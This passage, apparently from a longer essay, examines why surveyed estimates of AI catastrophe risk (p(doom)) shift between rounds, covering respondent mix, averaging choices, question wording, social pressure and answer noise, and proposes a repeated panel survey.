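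Most voters in Eli Lifland's 2022 poll thought AGI would be much more dangerous if it came early. If AI researchers had shared that view, their estimates should have risen noticeably between 2022 and 2023. They may not think the date matters much, or, like mako yass, they may have expected AGI sooner but found LLMs reassuring, so that the two changes offset each other. AI Impacts doesn't ask researchers how the risk depends on AGI's arrival date, so its surveys can't distinguish these explanations.

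Researchers' answers about what happens after HLMI give some support to the idea that they came to expect HLMI sooner but kept roughly the same view of what would follow. The median researcher gave the same answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that period. Those answers were a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans by then.

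AI researchers' dates moved much closer to those of forum members. Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the gap between the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and LessWrong's median date for the singularity shrank from more than 17 years to two. These aren't quite the same event. The two groups' risk estimates remained far apart. At the end of 2024, the LessWrong census mean for a catastrophe of any kind before 2100 was about twice the researchers' 18% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI.

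## Telling changed minds from changed questions and changed respondents

Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the LessWrong census, the average estimate of the risk fell by about four points, while the average among AI researchers rose by about two. LessWrong readers may have become slightly less worried and researchers more worried. But a group's average can also change by chance, or because different people answered, the question changed, or people became more willing to say what they already thought. Any of these could easily produce a change of four points.

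### Newcomers and long-standing members

A forum's average p(doom) can fall without anyone changing their mind if the mix of survey respondents changes, which is called a composition effect. For example, long-standing members might put p(doom) at 40% on average, and newcomers at 10%. If long-standing members give 80% of the answers to one survey, the average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%. If publicity then brings in new people, so that newcomers give half the answers to the next survey, the average falls to 25%.

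Now suppose that everyone also becomes five points more worried.

| | Long-standing members | Newcomers | Mix | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40% | 10% | 80/20 | 34% |
| Newcomers arrive | 40% | 10% | 50/50 | 25% |
| Everyone also rises by five points | 45% | 15% | 50/50 | 30% |

Someone comparing the first survey with the last would report that the average estimate fell from 34% to 30%, even though every member had become more worried. The change in the mix of respondents lowered the average by nine percentage points, and the change in beliefs raised it by five.

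If the survey records how long people have been members, an analyst can correct for this by giving the two groups their old weights. The corrected figure is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 39%, five points above the original 34%.

The LessWrong census records whether people have taken it before, and the share of repeat respondents rose from 31% in 2023 to 52% in 2024. If they were 30 points more worried than newcomers, as in the example, the change in mix alone would have raised the average by about six points. The observed fall of about four points would then mean that the average within each group fell by about ten. If the gap were only five points, the change in mix would have added about one point. A small gap seems more likely, since attending meetups had almost no correlation with people's answers, but the gap is worth calculating from the individual responses.

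Some people found LessWrong in 2023 because AI had frightened them, and these newcomers may have raised the average risk estimate.

Weighting doesn't help when people leave because of their views. Suppose half of the long-standing members put the risk at 20% and half put it at 60%. If half of those at 20% get bored with posts about AI and leave, the average among those who remain rises from 40% to about 47%, even though nobody has changed their estimate. Weighting by length of membership won't remove this increase.

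Even a label such as "expert" or "superforecaster" can cover quite different people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and one EA Forum member suspected this explained some of the gap between the two groups' estimates. Among the superforecasters, the 20% who were best at predicting other participants' answers had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

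### Choosing an average

Suppose five people give a p(doom) of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. Their median is 10% and their mean is 27.2%. If the two highest estimates rise to 50% and 99%, the mean rises to 33% but the median stays at 10%. A reader who sees only the median would miss that two of the five people changed their minds.

The median can also change much more than the mean. If only the middle person in a group of five changes their estimate, from 10% to 20%, the median doubles while the mean rises by two points. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had a similar result, so a journalist could truthfully have reported either that researchers' p(doom) had doubled or that it had barely moved.

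The geometric mean is very sensitive to the answers of the least worried people, though some forum members prefer it because it gives less weight to the most worried. For the original five answers, it is 10.6%. If the person at 1% goes down to 0.01%, the geometric mean falls to 4.2%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 27.2% to 27.0%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an analyst has to leave out such answers or replace them with a tiny number, and the result then depends on the number chosen. This matters in practice because the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 in the XPT was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

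It can even be unclear whether two groups are moving closer together. Before any discussion, the XPT's superforecasters privately gave a median probability of 0.5% for extinction from AI, and the AI experts gave 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that four months of discussion hadn't materially changed either group's views.

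The experts' median halved before ChatGPT came out. If the tournament had run a year later, somebody would probably have attributed the same fall to LLMs. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, thought the experts might have been persuaded or might have been reacting to news about AI safety. He didn't want to put much weight on the change, because people who had been talking to each other for months weren't giving independent answers.

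### Percentages and odds

For comparison with the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates about human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% from AI, both between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then asked the same people again, using a different form. It listed ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents gave their answers as "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause dropped to 1 in 15 million. For extinction from AI it dropped to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

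In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a follow-up in which the institute removed the lowest of the comparison probabilities. Several people then chose the lowest one left. They may have had no feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million, or they may just have meant that the risk was very small. In both cases, it would be a mistake to take either "1 in 30 million" or the original 2% literally.

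Karger also recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her estimate. As he remembered it, she said she had to be an optimist and then put the risk at about 15%, which many people would find terrifying.

Examples can make guesses more accurate as well as lower. During the interview, the host guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the answer of around 1 in 50,000. One success proves little, and Karger didn't know whether examples help on average. Researchers can test which way of asking works best for stings because they can look up the answer, but they can't do that for extinction.

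By the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the EA Forum in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic answered that a smaller effect could still be enormous. He imagined the new form lowering the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold. The medians would then be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, and the disagreement between the two groups would disappear.

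The experiment also changed both the format of the answer and the examples at once. One forum member suspected that the examples had influenced the answers, and suggested showing people the same rare events as percentages, or showing them odds for common events such as rolling a five. Another thought the format would matter by itself, because people usually see odds for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Testing each format with each set of examples would separate the two effects.

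Either way, it is a mistake to compare a percentage from one survey with odds from another.

### One person's different answers

Some changes of question are easy to see once pointed out, like the reversed catastrophe question in the LessWrong census. Different meanings of "doom" are harder to spot, as with Paul Christiano's April 2023 estimates. The table adds details from *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, an EA Forum post with readers' charts of his estimates, and from his replies to comments.

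| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Any AI takeover, including by AI that other AI systems build | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
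| AI systems built by humans take over, if nobody makes any effort to prevent it | About 50% |

Christiano could answer 11% or 50%, depending on the question. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that only the 15% was really related to his day job. The estimate that assumed "no effort" is especially hard to interpret, because he doubted that the idea was fully coherent when companies would want to control their products anyway.

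Careful readers still found the estimates confusing. The person who made one of the charts noticed that it seemed to imply a 50% chance of most people dying if AI takes over, because it showed 11% for most people dying and 22% for takeover. But only the 11% estimate had a ten-year limit. Christiano replied that he expected nearly all takeovers to happen within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

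Another LessWrong member questioned the estimates that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave in an interview. Buterin had put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The member's own numbers were 60% and 10%, so their p(doom) estimates differ by a factor of five even though they nearly agree on extinction by 2050. The member thought Buterin was too confident that doom, if it comes, will mean extinction by 2050.

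People who agree completely about the future can still give very different numbers. A reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, who both think that humanity will very probably lose control to AI and that AI probably won't kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Alice then wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control.

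It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat matching estimates as agreement. According to *Taboo p(doom)*, two people might have the same p(doom) even though one imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms and the other imagines a gradual loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone might live very well. They would probably want different responses.

This ambiguity may have grown since LLMs arrived, so a question that was fairly clear in 2015 could be vague in 2025 even if its wording stayed the same. An EA Forum reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that in the old scenario, where one AI rapidly takes over the world, nearly all the risk falls in the few years after AGI. Someone who believed in that scenario would give about the same answer whichever definition they had in mind. People now worry about a wider range of dangers, some of them slow. A person might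 also think that LLMs will never become AGI but that a later kind of AI will be hard to control, and so give a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

### What people are willing to say

One person who took the 2020 survey of AI risk researchers later said they had felt uneasy about answering honestly. They were giving 65% to things they expected many respected effective altruists to give 10%, and they worried about making themselves or the community look weird. They answered honestly anyway because they thought the survey was anonymous. But twice, after talking to people who might be put off by high numbers, they noticed that they had given lower estimates than usual for the arrival of transformative AI.

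Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey that produced much higher estimates, thought this kind of pressure was common. He argued that researchers sound sober when they call a danger unlikely but worth taking seriously, and sound like cranks when they call it likely. He believed the same pressure had led scientists to understate the danger of COVID in early 2020. People might also keep a high estimate to themselves because they don't want to cause a panic or spend time defending it.

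Another forum member wasn't convinced. If people hide high estimates in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than named ones, but three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. The member thought something else about his survey must be unusual, but admitted they didn't know what.

Suppose, though, that Bensinger was partly right, and that 30 members of a group of 100 privately believe 50% but say 20%. The other 70 believe and say 10%, so the reported average is 13%. Then famous scientists announce that they are worried too, and the 30 feel free to give their real estimate. The average rises to 22%, though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened in spring 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and others made the subject respectable.

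Social pressure can also push estimates up. Isaac King complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that many people were using a high number to show that they belonged, or just to start a conversation. He remembered a joke on Twitter that anyone whose p(doom) was too low could now be denied access to "the EA cuddle pile". A member at 2% surrounded by people at 40% may well give a higher number. It isn't clear whether upward or downward pressure is stronger on the forums, and the answer could differ between an anonymous survey and a comment thread.

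### Copying

When voters can see earlier answers, the order of voting can also change a poll's result. Suppose eleven people vote one after another. One privately puts the risk at 80% and the other ten put it at 20%, for an average of 25.5%. Each voter sees the earlier votes and moves halfway from their own view to the average of those votes. If the worried person votes first, the second person says 50%, the third says 42.5%, and so on, and the final average is about 40%. If the worried person votes last, the final average is about 23%, 17 points lower, although everyone's private view is the same in both cases.

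Real voters won't follow this rule exactly, but XPT participants described similar behaviour. One, a biologist, said they had just gone with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because they didn't have much to contribute. Another thought that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Joe Carlsmith's estimate and put in their own numbers.

The tournament also gave participants a list of earlier forecasts. An EA Forum member counted seven estimates of AI risk on it, four of them exactly 5%, and doubted it was a coincidence that the experts ended up close to 5%. A participant who had put extinction from AI at 22% thought many others had taken about 10% to be the extreme "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to sound even crazier.

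This is only a suspicion, because FRI didn't test it by showing the list to some participants and not others. Earlier forecasts are also informative, and people who know little about AI are right to be influenced by them. But that influence makes a survey of a hundred people less informative than a hundred independent opinions, and it could make estimates look stable from one survey to the next.

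### Whether anyone holds these beliefs

A more radical objection is that many of the numbers don't express beliefs. Bensinger had asked in a post why people in machine learning weren't more alarmed, given that about half the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. He suspected that extinction felt abstract to them and that each was waiting for someone else to react.

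An EA Forum member offered a simpler explanation, that most of these researchers didn't have a probability in mind. In the member's view, they distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, so they don't seriously consider extinction, and any number they give in a survey means very little. The member contrasted them with the officials who gave early advice on masks during COVID. One could accuse those officials of being too cautious about acting on the possibility that masks worked, because they had at least considered it, but one can't accuse researchers of ignoring a 10% risk they never believed in.

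The contradictory answers about losing control of AI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey support this. The objection applies less to somebody like Carlsmith, who worked out his number in a long report, although even he later doubted that number.

People's probability estimates are also a poor guide to what they would do. The XPT's superforecasters and experts disagreed about how likely AI is to cause extinction, yet when FRI asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000 among extinction risks, both gave AI the largest share. Karger wondered whether researchers should spend less time on disagreements about probabilities and more on identifying policies people already agree on.

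King wanted people to drop the term p(doom) for practical reasons too. In arguments on Twitter, people who wanted AI to advance faster dismissed the number as made up, and the discussion turned into a quarrel about probability theory. He pointed out that campaigners had persuaded the world to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without first asking everyone to accept a Bayesian estimate. With a general audience, he preferred to say plainly, for example, that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. He wanted people who like probabilities to name the exact event they are estimating.

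One reply was that plain language invites the equally unhelpful argument that all technologies are risky and we are still here. That argument is hard to answer without saying how large the risk is. In another discussion, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates* similarly said that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than a p(doom) of 50%.

A better defence came from a commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, who thought anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover needs at least a rough idea of how likely one is. The commenter constantly used conditional estimates, such as the risk if AI systems are scheming against their developers, or if the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead. Their main complaint about p(doom) was that nobody could tell which event it referred to.

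Another of King's readers argued that p(doom) figures are uninformative because they are rough guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Someone corrected the arithmetic by applying the factor to the odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so the range is from 1 to 90 up to 10 to 9, or about 1% to 50%. The sceptic felt that this proved the point. The number can still be useful, since even a 1% risk of extinction is a good reason to act, but a person whose range is that wide can't sensibly claim that ChatGPT raised their estimate from 10% to 13%.

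### How much the same answer varies

If a number reflects a belief, the same person should give about the same number a week later unless something relevant has happened. Christiano says his own numbers vary more than that.

Variation like this has little effect on a large group's average, but it makes any count of who changed their mind unreliable. Suppose that each member's answer on a given day typically differs from their usual view by 15 points. With 250 members, these differences mostly cancel out, and the group's average is off by only about one point. But if those 250 people answered twice without changing their views, about 64% of them would appear to have moved by more than ten points.

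The most worried people in the first survey would also appear to become less worried. Some of them were unusually gloomy that day and would answer closer to their normal level the next time. The most optimistic people would appear to become more worried for the same reason. Anyone who followed only the pessimists could easily mistake this change for evidence that LLMs had reassured them.

Some variation comes from carelessness. XPT participants complained that teammates had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and that one person had predicted that fewer than a hundred more humans would ever live. The tournament had 59 questions, so tired participants presumably made some of these mistakes. The superforecasters' published median for extinction from AI by 2100 also varied, from 0.38% in the main tournament to 0.225% in another of its surveys, perhaps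 because not all of the same people answered both.

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied how consistent people's forecasts are. They recruited 1,147 people for seven surveys. In the first and fifth, participants answered the same two sets of questions with the formats swapped. If they had first given the probability that a quantity would reach some level, they later gave the level that matched some probability, and vice versa. The questions concerned ordinary measurable quantities, which people probably find easier to forecast than extinction. A difference between someone's two answers could come from the change of format as well as the passage of time, so for p(doom) it would be better to keep the format the same and ask again after a week or two.

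### A panel that could separate the causes

The obvious remedy is to survey the same panel of forum members every six months or so, which would remove most of the effect of changes in who responds. A panel would also measure the average change more precisely. The margin of error would be about 2.6 points for a panel of 250 people whose answers vary by 15 points from day to day, compared with about 5.6 points for two separate surveys of 250 people whose answers are as spread out as those in the LessWrong census. Asking everyone to answer the first round twice, two weeks apart, would show how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened.

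The questions should never change, and each should name its outcome and deadline. Extinction, an AI takeover that most people survive, and a permanent dictatorship run by people using AI each need a separate question. The panel would give the probability that AGI arrives in each of several periods, then the probability of each outcome if it does. Risk estimates can depend on timelines. In one survey of the XPT's superforecasters, their median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

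It would also help to ask separately whether people expect governments and companies to respond effectively, because a single p(doom) figure doesn't show whether that expectation has changed. One of Christiano's readers put the risk at over 95% without an effective response, and said that all the movement in their p(doom) came from changing views about whether there would be one.

Panel members should give their own estimates before seeing the group's. The organisers could then show them the group's answers, let them revise, and record both figures. This would separate members' own impressions from the views they hold after considering other people's. To measure social pressure, the organisers could tell a random half of the panel that their names will appear next to their estimates and promise the other half anonymity. If the gap between the two halves shrinks over the years, people have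 become more willing to say what they think.

Some members will drop out, and the organisers should publish their last answers in case bored or despairing members are more likely to leave. Answering the same questions repeatedly may also affect people's answers, by making them think harder about AI or making them reluctant to contradict themselves. Adding a group of newcomers in each round, and reporting their results separately, would help to detect this.

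A panel that starts now can't measure what its members believed in October 2022, and their memories would be a poor substitute. But it could measure how they react to the next surprising model if it collects their first answers before the model comes out.
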